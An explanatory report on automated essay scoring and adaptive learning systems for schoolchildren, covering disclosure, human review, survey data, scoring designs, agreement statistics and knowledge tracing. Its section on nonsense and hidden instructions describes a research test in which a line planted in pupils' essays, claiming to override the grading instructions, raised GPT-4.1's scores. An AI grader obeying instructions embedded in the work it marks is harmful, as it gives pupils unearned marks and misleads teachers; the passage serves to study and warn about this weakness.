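# Transparency and human oversight of automated grading and learning recommendations for schoolchildren

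## What do automated grading and recommendation systems decide about schoolchildren?

Automated grading and recommendation systems are computer programs that score pupils' work, choose what pupils study next, or recommend a class or course for them. Research on AI in education goes back more than 40 years, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, a chapter on its 2024 international survey of teachers. Everyday use is more recent and grew rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

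Two kinds of software grade pupils' work. An automated scoring engine assigns a score to a pupil's written answer. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general AI model that generates text, and a teacher can ask it to grade work it was not specially trained to grade. A third kind of software, the adaptive learning system, chooses a pupil's next task or lesson based on their earlier answers.

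### One pupil's year

Leah is an invented 13-year-old at an American school, and her year combines arrangements that a real pupil might meet separately.

In October Leah writes an essay on whether her town should close its centre to cars. Her English teacher gives the essay and the marking criteria to an LLM, which returns a score of 3 out of 6 and a few sentences of comment. The teacher can change the score, rewrite the comments or discard both before Leah sees anything. If Leah thinks a 3 is unfair, she can say so after class, but she may not know that the LLM suggested it.

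If Leah had written the same essay in a state test, a scoring engine outside her school might have marked it. Leah, her parents and her teacher would see a total weeks later. Her teacher could not change it. Only the exam body could, typically after someone asks for a rescore (a second scoring of the answer).

The decisions of Leah's maths program are less visible. Leah gets several fraction questions wrong, and the program sends her back to a unit from the year before. She sees the unit, but not the lessons she might have had instead or the estimate of her ability that the program used to rule them out. Her teacher has a dashboard and can assign something else, but with 28 pupils moving at different speeds, she would first have to notice the change. Leah's parents see nothing unless they happen to be looking at the screen, and they receive no mark or letter they could dispute.

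In May, Leah's school decides who will take algebra next year. It combines her maths grade with her score on a computer-marked test, and she falls just below the cut-off. The head of maths and the school counsellor see both numbers and can overrule the result. Leah's parents get a letter naming the course she will take. They can ask for a different course if they know this is allowed, but the letter leaves out that Leah spent the spring on last year's fractions and never reached the unit that much of the test covered.

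In the English classroom, the person best placed to spot a mistake can also fix it. This is no longer true once the result is used outside the classroom. By May, only Leah knows about the fractions, and the people who can change her course are looking at two numbers.

In *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), J.B. Branch distinguishes systems that support a decision from systems that make one, and sees more promise in the supporting kind. The distinction is useful, but which kind a system is depends on how people use its output. Leah's algebra result is officially advice, but if the school follows it for every child below the cut-off, the system is in effect making the decision.

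### Assessment, constructs and placement

Summative assessment counts towards a grade, a qualification or progression to the next stage. Formative assessment guides learning and doesn't count towards a final result. In the OECD's survey, 81% of teachers said they frequently or always watch pupils at work and give immediate feedback, which is formative, and 73% said they frequently or always set an assessment at the end of a unit. An end-of-unit test could be either, depending on whether the mark goes into the record.

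The software does not determine whether a score is formative or summative. The 3 out of 6 on Leah's essay is formative if her teacher uses it to plan the next lesson and summative if she enters it in the gradebook. She could do either with the same output, or change her mind later. The difference matters in law as well as in teaching. In England, the government has told teachers to keep AI to "low-stakes" marking, as the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reported. Because this limits how a school uses a score, someone at the school has to make sure it is followed.

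A construct is the knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure. If a history question is supposed to test what a pupil knows about the causes of a war, a score lowered for poor spelling partly reflects something outside the construct. *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Stephens, 2026) covers a webinar where Daniella McNamara, who directs a learning engineering institute at Arizona State University, told teachers that they should decide what a test is for before setting it, because checks on reading comprehension and writing may need different scoring. Without a stated construct, people can check whether a machine's score matches another score, but not whether it is right.

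Placement is a decision about which class, course or level a pupil enters. It is usually based on earlier assessments, so any errors in them carry over.

Singapore runs an adaptive learning system on its national teaching platform. According to the OECD, the system uses machine learning to analyse pupils' responses, infer which concepts they have mastered, and recommend what each should study. The recommendation depends on the inference about what a child knows, which can be wrong even when the program has marked every answer correctly.

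### Three kinds of transparency

People who call for transparency in school software can mean very different things, and a school can provide one of them without the others.

Disclosure means telling pupils and parents that a school or exam body used an automated system, and for what. For Leah, it would be a line under the essay comments saying that an LLM drafted them. England's Department for Education wants teachers to be open about their use of AI, according to the BBC, but teachers have some reason to keep quiet. In *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, about half of pupils and half of parents agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing the job.

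Documentation describes the system as a whole: what its makers built it to measure, how they tested it, how often it makes mistakes and for which groups of children. It is most useful to school districts, exam bodies and researchers. Branch wants US states to require an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a written study of a system's likely effects, for high-risk systems in schools. One reason is that many districts lack the capacity to check vendors' claims.

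An explanation is an account of why a particular pupil got a particular result. Leah would need to hear that her essay never dealt with the shopkeepers' objections, or that she was sent back a year because she got four questions about denominators wrong. Good documentation doesn't supply this. An engine's makers might publish that it agrees with human markers nine times in ten, but Leah still wouldn't know whether a human marker would have agreed with the grade it gave her essay.

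### Three moments for human review

Human review means that a person examines an automated result and has the power to change it. Reading a state test score doesn't count as review if the teacher can't do anything about it.

Teachers can review an automated result before anyone issues it. A 2026 Oklahoma law requires them to review anything AI produces before they use it in the classroom, according to Sequeira's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. England leaves review to professional duty. Teachers there may mark with AI, but the Department for Education (2023) gives them and their school final responsibility. Reviewing results first works for essays, which can wait overnight for a teacher. It is hard to see how it would work for a maths program that picks a new task every minute or two for each child in the room.

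A person can also review a result afterwards, if somebody asks. An education specialist quoted in Fortune (2025) said pupils should have a way to alert teachers to AI grading that seems too harsh or inconsistent, with the final decision left to the educator. Reviewing only contested results takes less staff time, but it helps only the children who complain. Children who don't know that a machine was involved, or that another result was possible, have little reason to complain, so this kind of review depends directly on disclosure and explanation. It also misses errors in a pupil's favour, because few families appeal against a high mark.

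The remaining option is to monitor the whole system by comparing its results across many pupils and looking for drift or groups it treats worse. Branch's memo calls for such ongoing monitoring, along with a procedure for handling incidents. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single essay, such as a small, steady penalty on pupils who are still learning English. It won't change Leah's 3 unless somebody corrects the individual scores.

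### Why children are in a different position from adults

Adults who dislike an automated service can sometimes switch to another, but schoolchildren usually can't choose their maths program, and their teachers may not have chosen it either. Laird and colleagues found that 24% of US teachers had seen AI automatically added to a tool they already used. Only 20% of parents said their child's school had asked for their views on its use of AI.

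Children also depend on adults to object for them, and adults disagree about how much say families should have. In the same survey, 72% of parents and 43% of teachers thought parents should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before the school uses them. Oklahoma's law gives parents that option. An opt-out lets a family refuse a tool in advance, but it doesn't help a family that accepted the tool and now disputes a result. It also favours children whose parents read the letters schools send home.

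A wrong score at 13 can shape which course a pupil takes at 14, which in turn affects the courses open to them later. An adult applying for a loan has a longer record to set against one bad score. Younger children are also less able to recognise a bad result, because judging whether a lesson is too easy or a comment is mistaken takes some of the knowledge they are still acquiring. Robert Carroll, a New York legislator whom Sequeira interviewed, uses AI at work but wants most of it out of classrooms up to eighth grade because, he argues, children have yet to master the skills it would assist. Even his bill makes an exception for diagnostic testing. Much of the current political argument is about children's own use of AI, and it can overlook schools' use of AI to measure them.

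### How many schools and teachers use these systems

Most surveys measure whether teachers use AI at all, and the reported shares are high. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Education Week, 2026) reports that 62% of US teachers surveyed from August to October 2026 said they used AI tools in their classrooms, compared with 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023. Gallup found a similar share, 59%, for last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

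Grading is a small part of how teachers use AI. The clearest US figures come from Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which surveyed 545 teachers in April and May. It found that 62% had used AI for their work, and 15% of those users had used it to grade or write feedback. That is about 9% of all teachers, though with a sample this small the true share could easily be 6% or 12%. British results are similar. Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* reports a June YouGov poll in which eight in ten UK teachers used AI and 8% of those users marked or graded with it. The National Education Union's *State of education*, a February 2026 survey of its members in England, found that 7% of teachers marked with AI. Among secondary teachers, the share rose from 6% to 10% in a year.

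Some surveys give far higher numbers. The Walton Family Foundation's *Teaching for Tomorrow*, which draws on 2025 Gallup polling, found that 16% of US teachers graded with AI at least monthly. Laird and colleagues found 45% for the 2024–25 school year, but they asked about "grading tools", which could include self-marking multiple-choice quizzes. In England, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that 46% of AI-using teachers use it for marking, but then concludes that most use does not involve marking. The 46% figure is too far from the union's 7%, recorded only months later, to carry much weight.

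The pattern across OECD countries in 2024 was similar to that in the 2026 polls, though fewer teachers used AI. The OECD reports that, on average, about 36% of teachers had used AI and a quarter of those users assessed or marked work with it. That is about 9% of all teachers. AI use varied widely between countries, from around 75% of teachers in Singapore to fewer than 20% in France and Japan.

| Survey | Teachers asked | Any AI use | Marking or grading | Personalising |
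|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | US, spring 2026 | 62% | about 9% | about 25% (custom learning plans) |
| Kenney | UK, June 2026 | about 80% | about 6% | no figure |
| National Education Union | England, February 2026 | 76% | 7% | no figure |
| Walton Family Foundation | US, 2025 | no figure | 16%, at least monthly | 28%, at least monthly (adapting materials) |
| Laird and colleagues | US, 2024–25 | 85% | 45% ("grading tools") | 41% (adaptive testing) |
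| OECD | OECD average, 2024 | 36% | about 9% | no figure |

*All figures are shares of all teachers. "About" marks a rounded figure or one calculated from the share of AI users.*

Personalisation is harder to count because the word covers both teachers who ask a chatbot for help and then decide what to hand out, and adaptive learning systems that choose the task themselves. The 40% of AI users in the Ipsos poll who said they had created custom learning plans were describing the first. The OECD's survey comes closer to measuring the second. Euronews (2025) reports that 39% of the AI-using teachers in that survey had AI automatically adjust the difficulty of lesson materials.

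Teacher surveys probably undercount adaptive software. In autumn 2023, fewer than a quarter of teachers told the research organisation RAND that they used AI, according to Education Week (2024). Of those who did, 61% used an adaptive learning system at least weekly, according to CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*. But the study's examples of AI tools included Google Classroom and Khan Academy, and many teachers who used those products presumably didn't think of them as AI.

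There is less data on whole school systems. In the Ipsos poll, 21% of teachers said their school provides AI software for pupils and 44% said it provides some for teachers, but these figures don't show what the software does. Polls of teachers also leave out exam bodies, including those responsible for the US state tests that scoring engines mark, so they can miss automated scoring of children whose teachers never use AI.

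*Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026. In the survey, 58% had no guidance, written or spoken, on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had some, 36% said it encouraged them to grade with AI, 10% said it discouraged them, and 54% said it did neither. Whether an LLM reads Leah's essay therefore depends largely on which English teacher she has, and in most schools her parents could not find out from the school's policy.

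## How does a machine arrive at a grade?

Every program that grades writing turns the text into numbers and calculates a score from them. The idea dates from 1966, when the educational psychologist Ellis Page described Project Essay Grade. Page separated the qualities a marker looks for, such as a clear argument ("trins", from "intrinsic"), from the stand-ins a computer could count, such as essay length ("proxes", from "approximation"). *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Page's scores had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 with human markers' scores, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. The US testing organisation ETS has used an engine called e-rater since 1999. Researchers turned to neural networks around 2016 and to LLMs after ChatGPT appeared.

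Software can grade some questions by applying a simple rule. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, Williamson gives the example of a question whose answer is "oxygen". Examiners write a rule specifying which misspellings earn the mark and whether the chemical symbol does, and the software applies it. Nobody can list all the acceptable answers to an essay question, so designers need another way to score the text.

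### Three designs

A feature-based engine is the closest relative of Page's program. Its designers choose what to measure, such as spelling errors, sentence length or the rarity of the vocabulary. They then take a batch of essays that people have already marked, and a statistical procedure finds the weight for each measurement that brings the calculated scores closest to the human ones. An invented engine with two features might use this formula:

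score = 1.0 + (0.01 × number of words) − (0.2 × number of spelling errors)

If Leah's essay has 300 words and five spelling errors, the engine gives it 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. It will give the same essay a 3 every time. An expert can trace the result to its parts, since every 100 words add one point and each spelling error subtracts a fifth of a point. A real engine may use more than a thousand features, but an expert can trace its calculation in the same way.

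*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine of this kind, built in Estonia with 108 features. The best version for scoring punctuation in ninth-grade essays needed only three features: how often a correction tool added, removed or replaced a punctuation mark. The best version for vocabulary used ten, including the variety of words and the share of rare ones. The team used the engine only for the five marking categories that concern language, and relied on LLMs for argument and the use of sources.

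A neural network also learns from essays that people have marked, but nobody chooses the features. The software converts the words into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, each with adjustable weights. The first scores are arbitrary. A training procedure compares each one with the human score, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over many essays. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same essay always gets the same score. But no single weight stands for anything like "spelling", and an expert who inspected all of them still couldn't say why Leah got a 3. Williamson points out that, without further tests, nobody could rule out that such a system's score depended only on the first half of a pupil's answer.

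A prompted LLM needs no marked essays. Its makers trained it to predict the next words in vast amounts of general text. A teacher or exam body gives it the question, the answer and a rubric (the marking criteria), and it generates text that includes the score. The prompt can be as simple as one sentence asking for a mark according to the mark scheme, as in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026). Karjus and colleagues instead sent the model each essay nine times, once for each marking category, and asked for reasons before the score.

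Because most LLMs pick words partly at random, a teacher who submits Leah's essay twice may get a 3 and then a 4. Companies also update their models without notice, so a prompt that worked in October could give different marks in May. Experts can't trace how an LLM arrived at a score, and the reasons it writes beside the score may not match that process.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network | Prompted LLM |
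|---|---|---|---|
| What does it learn from? | Marked answers and chosen features | Marked answers | General text; the prompt supplies the rubric |
| Does the same answer always get the same score? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Can experts fully trace the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the score depend on relevant features? | Designers control this | Unknown without tests | Unknown without tests |
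| Can anyone list all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it learn bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it learn bias from other text? | No | No | Yes |

*Adapted from Williamson's comparison.*

Developers also combine the designs, for example by giving an LLM extra training on marked answers. A prompted LLM is attractive because it does not need this training. Exam boards in England rarely reuse or pre-test their questions, so a new paper has no marked answers for an engine to learn from. The prompted LLM is therefore the easiest design to apply to a new question, but it is also the hardest to inspect.

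### Exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers usually judge a scoring system by comparing its scores with those of human markers. The table below shows invented scores from one person and two machines for eight essays, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Essay | Human | Machine A | Squared gap, A | Machine B | Squared gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
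| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 16 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the machine and the human give the same score. Both machines match the human on four of the eight essays, so both have an exact agreement of 50%. But A is never off by more than one point, while B is off by two points on every essay where it differs from the human.

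Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) captures that difference. It squares each gap, so that a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and then allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap if the scores were in random order)

For machine A, the average squared gap is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. To get the chance figure, compare every human score with every score from A, which makes 64 pairs. Their average squared gap is 2.0. The QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.75. For machine B the average squared gap is 2.0 and the chance figure is 3.0, which gives 1 − 2.0 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.33. (The standard formula also divides each squared gap by a constant, which cancels out.)

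A machine that gave every essay a 3 would come within a point of the human grader on six essays out of eight. Its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) would be 0, because it doesn't distinguish good essays from bad ones. This is why researchers seldom rely on simple percentages of agreement.

Testing organisations generally accept a QWK above 0.70 and regard one above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). But when nearly all pupils get the same mark, chance agreement is so high that QWK can be low even though the scores almost always match.

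### How often human markers disagree

Perfect agreement with a human marker is an unreasonable target, because a second human wouldn't achieve it either. In Estonia's upper secondary essay exam, two experts mark each essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 pupils who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher score. Pupils appeal when they expect to gain, so that share isn't representative of all essays, but it shows that even double marking leaves mistakes.

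Fox and colleagues measured disagreement between examiners on mock papers for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently. Their agreement, measured by QWK, was 0.84 in maths, 0.69 in the sciences and 0.65 in English. The figures for the sciences and English are below the 0.70 that testing organisations usually ask of a machine.

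### Recent tests on schoolchildren's work

Karjus and colleagues (January 2026) tested LLMs on essays from trial exams that Estonia held in spring 2024. They had 781 essays from ninth grade and 764 from twelfth. Two assessors had marked each essay in nine categories, for a maximum of 27 points. The researchers compared the models' totals with the average of the two assessors' totals.

In ninth grade, the scores from the five OpenAI and Google models differed from that average by 2.7 to 4.2 points. The team tested two of the models in twelfth grade, and the scores from these two were off by an average of 3.4 and 5.0 points. The worse of the two, GPT-4.1, gave pupils an average of 4.7 points more than the assessors did, so nearly all its errors were in the pupil's favour. An exam body could correct this by lowering every score, but it would need human marks from the same exam to know by how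 much.

The team also checked how many totals fell within the range of the human marks. They defined this range generously, from the sum of the lower of the two assessors' marks in each category to the sum of the higher marks. Between 46% and 68% of the models' totals fell within it in ninth grade, and between 36% and 55% in twelfth. The paper concludes that the models always stayed within the human range, which these figures contradict. The feature-based engine did better than the LLMs on punctuation, spelling and formatting, partly because it could award fractions of a point, while the LLMs could only give whole points.

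Those models are now out of date, and newer ones have done better on British exam papers. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which supplied the data from its own mock exams. They collected 32,534 answers, some handwritten, to 328 questions and measured how closely each model agreed with each of the two examiners.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners (QWK) | Examiners with each other (QWK) |
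|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

*Figures from Fox and colleagues.*

A model can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other by giving marks between theirs. If one examiner gives an essay 17 and the other gives it 21, a model that gives it 19 is two marks from each of them, although they are four marks apart. Marking near the middle is useful in a second marker, but it doesn't show that the model's judgement is better than an examiner's. The English result also covers only eight questions and 899 essays. The table shows the best model in each subject, chosen after the results were known, whereas a school would have to choose one beforehand.

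That choice matters more than the GCSE results suggest. Tian and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the company Colleague AI, tested four models on Massachusetts state test answers from pupils in grades 3 to 10. Trained markers had already scored the answers. The team gave each model the official rubric and example answers at different score levels.

| Model | Maths | Science | Reading | Writing |
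|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.95 (84%) | 0.83 (58%) | 0.79 (41%) | 0.50 (31%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 (66%) | no figure (55%) | 0.56 (26%) | 0.39 (27%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 (54%) | 0.82 (54%) | 0.89 (51%) | 0.76 (44%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 (61%) | 0.83 (58%) | 0.84 (52%) | 0.78 (51%) |

*QWK with the official score, and exact agreement in brackets. Reading and writing are two scores for the same English answers. Figures from Tian and colleagues.*

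GPT-5 was the best of the four at maths, where it came close to the agreement between the state's markers, but the second worst at writing. A school that tested it on fractions and then used it for essays would find it much less reliable. The study is small, with 822 answers to 166 questions, and some models returned scores for fewer answers than others. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the gap between 0.95 and 0.50 is too large to dismiss.

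Classroom work may be harder still for machines to mark. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), a university study, reviews earlier research and finds that machines agree best with people on standardised public collections of essays. Agreement is markedly weaker on smaller sets of real classroom work, the kind a teacher like Leah's would mark.

### How the subject and the prompt change the result

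The most detailed recent evidence comes from universities. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with human markers at Durham University. On structured physics questions, the models ranked the answers by quality much as the human markers did. This held for 1,151 GCSE, A-level and textbook questions as well as for university exams, but an AI model had written all those answers, and real pupils make different mistakes.

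For essays, however, even human markers barely agreed on which scripts were better. Five people marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, and the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. The LLMs at first gave an average mark of 52 out of 100, compared with 66 from the human markers. Adding example essays with their marks raised the models' average to 64 and sharply reduced their typical error, but their ranking of the scripts still had almost no relationship to the human ranking. The examples had shown the models what a typical mark looked like, and giving nearly every script a typical mark keeps the average error low. Because the human markers disagreed so much, there was also no reliable ranking for a machine to match.

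The same team gave the models incorrect solutions to the school and textbook questions. The models' combined mark was then off by an average of 32% of the available marks, compared with 8% when they had the correct solutions. A mistake in a teacher's answer key could therefore lead the models to mark down correct answers across a whole class.

Small changes in wording can do as much damage. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used a university computer-vision exam on which two people had marked each of 570 students. The two markers' totals differed by an average of 2.6 points out of 35. The best LLM's totals differed from the markers' average by only 1.6 points, but this comparison favours the LLM because averaging two markers removes some of their error.

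The researchers then added three sentences to the prompt, telling the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit if the code didn't run. Of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 14 became unusable, with average errors of at least 8 points. Three of them gave almost every student zero. Commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became harsher but stayed usable. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same instructions made ten of the open models worse and seven better, because those seven had been too generous before. A teacher could easily write such instructions in good faith and couldn't know their effect without checking the results against some human marks.

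Telling a model to mark more leniently may only partly fix its grading. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tried strict and lenient instructions on about 28 undergraduate maths scripts. The lenient instructions brought all six models' scores closer to the human ones. But for one model, the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so its marks were closer on average but a poorer guide to who had done well. With so few scripts, that drop could partly be chance.

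### Why agreement is not validity

High agreement shows that a machine can predict the marks people give, but not that it measures the construct, which for Leah's essay is the ability to argue a case in writing. If pupils in her year who argue well also tend to write more, a program that only counted words would agree fairly well with the markers without measuring argument. Williamson cites assessment researchers who warn that machines can reach high correlations while relying on different features from humans. They add that scoring engines typically assess only a small part of a test's definition of good writing.

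Trying to bring an engine's scores closer to human ones can make a test less valid. Designers of a feature-based engine have to decide whether to include essay length, which may improve agreement even though the test isn't meant to measure length. With a neural network, nobody makes that decision, and training will use length if it helps predict the human marks on the training essays.

Human marks are also an imperfect standard. If examiners give too much credit for polished phrasing, a machine that matches them exactly will do the same. An examiner's odd judgements affect only the scripts that examiner marks, but when a machine disagrees with examiners, it may repeat the same error on every script with a certain feature. This is one way particular groups of children can lose marks.

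Errors can also occur before scoring starts. Most pupils in England still write their exam answers by hand, so software has to transcribe them first. Williamson warns that LLM-based transcription can replace an unusual word with a common one or silently correct a mistake. If the test measures spelling, the pupil then gets credit for something she didn't write.

To find out what a machine gives marks for, researchers change one thing about an answer and check whether the score changes. Repeating a paragraph, for example, shouldn't raise a pupil's score.

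### Nonsense, padding and hidden instructions

The best-known demonstration that grading software can give nonsense a high mark came from Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2014, he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turned up to three keywords into a grammatical essay with long words and no meaning. A commercial scoring engine gave one of these essays 5.4 out of 6. Any human marker would have seen that it was gibberish, but it had many of the surface features that go with high marks.

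Neural networks didn't solve the problem. Williamson cites 2023 research in which engines built on BERT, an early language model from Google, were more likely than a feature-based engine to give undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language. That result may not hold for the much larger LLMs that teachers now prompt. In another earlier study, pasting in a second copy of an answer raised the score from a BERT-era engine by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

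In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) repeated the copying test on a newer system, in which LLMs pick out relevant features of an answer and a simpler formula turns them into a score. Both work for Acuity Insights, which built the system. It scored 545 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. In these answers, university students explained how they would handle situations such as a quarrel in a project group.

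| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer pasted in twice | 2.82 |
| Added sentence restating the situation | 3.12 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 50% of characters altered at random | 1.70 |

*Figures from Walsh and Ivan.*

Copying now lowered the score slightly, and padding made no difference even though it lengthened the average answer by 77%. Off-topic answers scored much lower, while a memorised phrase still earned a little credit. These are good results for a test of teamwork and judgement, where spelling doesn't matter. In an English exam, a system whose scores barely changed when nearly a third of the characters were wrong would be failing to measure part of what the exam is meant to test. A vendor's claim that its system is robust therefore means little until a school knows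 what the test was for.

LLMs also have a weakness that earlier engines, which count features and can't follow instructions, didn't have. An LLM receives the rubric and the pupil's answer as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that the pupil writes in the answer. Karjus and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 by adding a line to the end of 100 ninth-grade essays that claimed to override the grading instructions and demanded the maximum score. Every essay gained at least 2 points out of 27, the average gain was 6.4, and one essay gained 16.

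The researchers tested only one model, with a prompt that had no protection against such tricks. Developers can tell the model to treat everything in the essay as material to mark, and other defences are in development. A teacher would probably spot the line at once when reading the essay, but might miss it when pasting in 30 essays to save an evening's marking.

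## How does learning software decide what a child studies next?

An adaptive learning system can mark most maths answers with a simple rule, so it rarely gets a mark wrong. Choosing the next task is harder. The software estimates what the pupil knows from her answers so far, then applies a rule to that estimate to pick a task. Her answer to that task changes the estimate.

Some learning software uses rules that are easy to follow. On ASSISTments, an American maths platform, pupils have moved on from a skill after three correct answers in a row (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*). A pupil could check that herself. Other systems calculate the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill and move her on when it reaches a threshold. To check one of those, she would need to know the settings behind the calculation.

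### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The most common calculation is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson set out in *Knowledge tracing* (1994) for a program that taught computer programming. MATHia, a maths program with more than 500,000 American pupils, still uses it to determine when a pupil has mastered a skill, according to *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* by Stinar, Lee and colleagues.

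The method assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't. Each skill has four quantities:

- Prior knowledge is the probability that the pupil knew the skill before the first question.
- Learning is the probability that a pupil who doesn't know the skill picks it up while working on a question.
- Slip is the probability that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- Guess is the probability that a pupil who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.

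The current estimate, P, starts at the value for prior knowledge. After a correct answer, the software calculates:

K = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

After a wrong answer, it calculates:

K = P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

The top of each fraction is the probability that the pupil knows the skill and gives that answer. The bottom is the probability that she gives that answer at all, whether or not she knows the skill. The software then allows for the chance that she has just learned it:

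new P = K + (1 − K) × learning

Suppose Leah's program sets prior knowledge at 0.4, learning at 0.1, slip at 0.1 and guess at 0.2. She answers her first question correctly, so K = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. Sam, an invented pupil at another school, uses a program with the same settings, except that guess is 0.4. Both children answer two questions correctly.

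| | Leah (guess 0.2) | Sam (guess 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one correct answer | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| After two correct answers | 0.95 | 0.82 |

If both programs use a mastery threshold of 0.9, Leah moves on and Sam gets more problems of the same kind. They gave identical answers, and neither child can see the setting that caused the different results. A third correct answer would raise Sam's mastery estimate to 0.92, and he would move on. A wrong answer would lower it to 0.49, and he would then need three more correct answers in a row.

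Sam's setting may be reasonable. If his questions offer only two or three options, two correct answers are weaker evidence than two he had to write himself. The threshold is also a choice. Doroudi and Brunskill give 0.95 as the usual figure, and at that level even Leah, whose unrounded estimate is 0.945, would have to continue.

The estimate also depends on what the program counts as a correct answer. In MATHia's data, according to Stinar and colleagues, an answer counts as correct only if the pupil gets it right on the first attempt without a hint. If Leah's program did the same and she had asked for a hint on her second question, perhaps only to make sure, her estimate would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.37.

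The standard version of the method also assumes that pupils never forget a skill they have mastered. A program that tracks many skills often treats them as independent, as *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) explains. Both assumptions are plainly false for fractions, but they are visible, and anyone with the four numbers and a record of the answers can redo the calculation on a pocket calculator.

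### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test estimates a pupil's general level in a subject, usually with a method called item response theory. It places pupils and questions on the same scale. In the simplest version:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a pupil's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance falls to 27% if the question is one unit harder and rises to 73% if it is one unit easier. After each answer, the software revises its estimate of the pupil's ability and looks for a question near that level.

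An adaptive test favours questions that the pupil has about an even chance of answering correctly, because a question gives the most information when the result is uncertain. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the information from a question is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.09 when the pupil is 90% likely to get it right. The standard error, or typical error in the final estimate, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It is about 0.45 units after 20 well-matched questions, compared with 0.75 after 20 of the easy ones. An adaptive test can therefore be shorter than an ordinary one.

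Families can no longer check a result in the most familiar way, by counting the right answers. Because the software keeps adjusting the difficulty, most pupils get roughly half the questions right. Leah and a pupil two years ahead of her might both answer 15 out of 30 correctly and get very different scores. To check hers, she would need to know the difficulty of each question, which test makers usually work out from thousands of other pupils' answers.

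### Neural knowledge tracing

Neural knowledge tracing replaces the four quantities with a neural network trained on many pupils' records to predict whether a pupil's next answer will be correct. These predictions tend to be more accurate, but a teacher can't retrace the calculation, as is also the case with a neural scoring engine.

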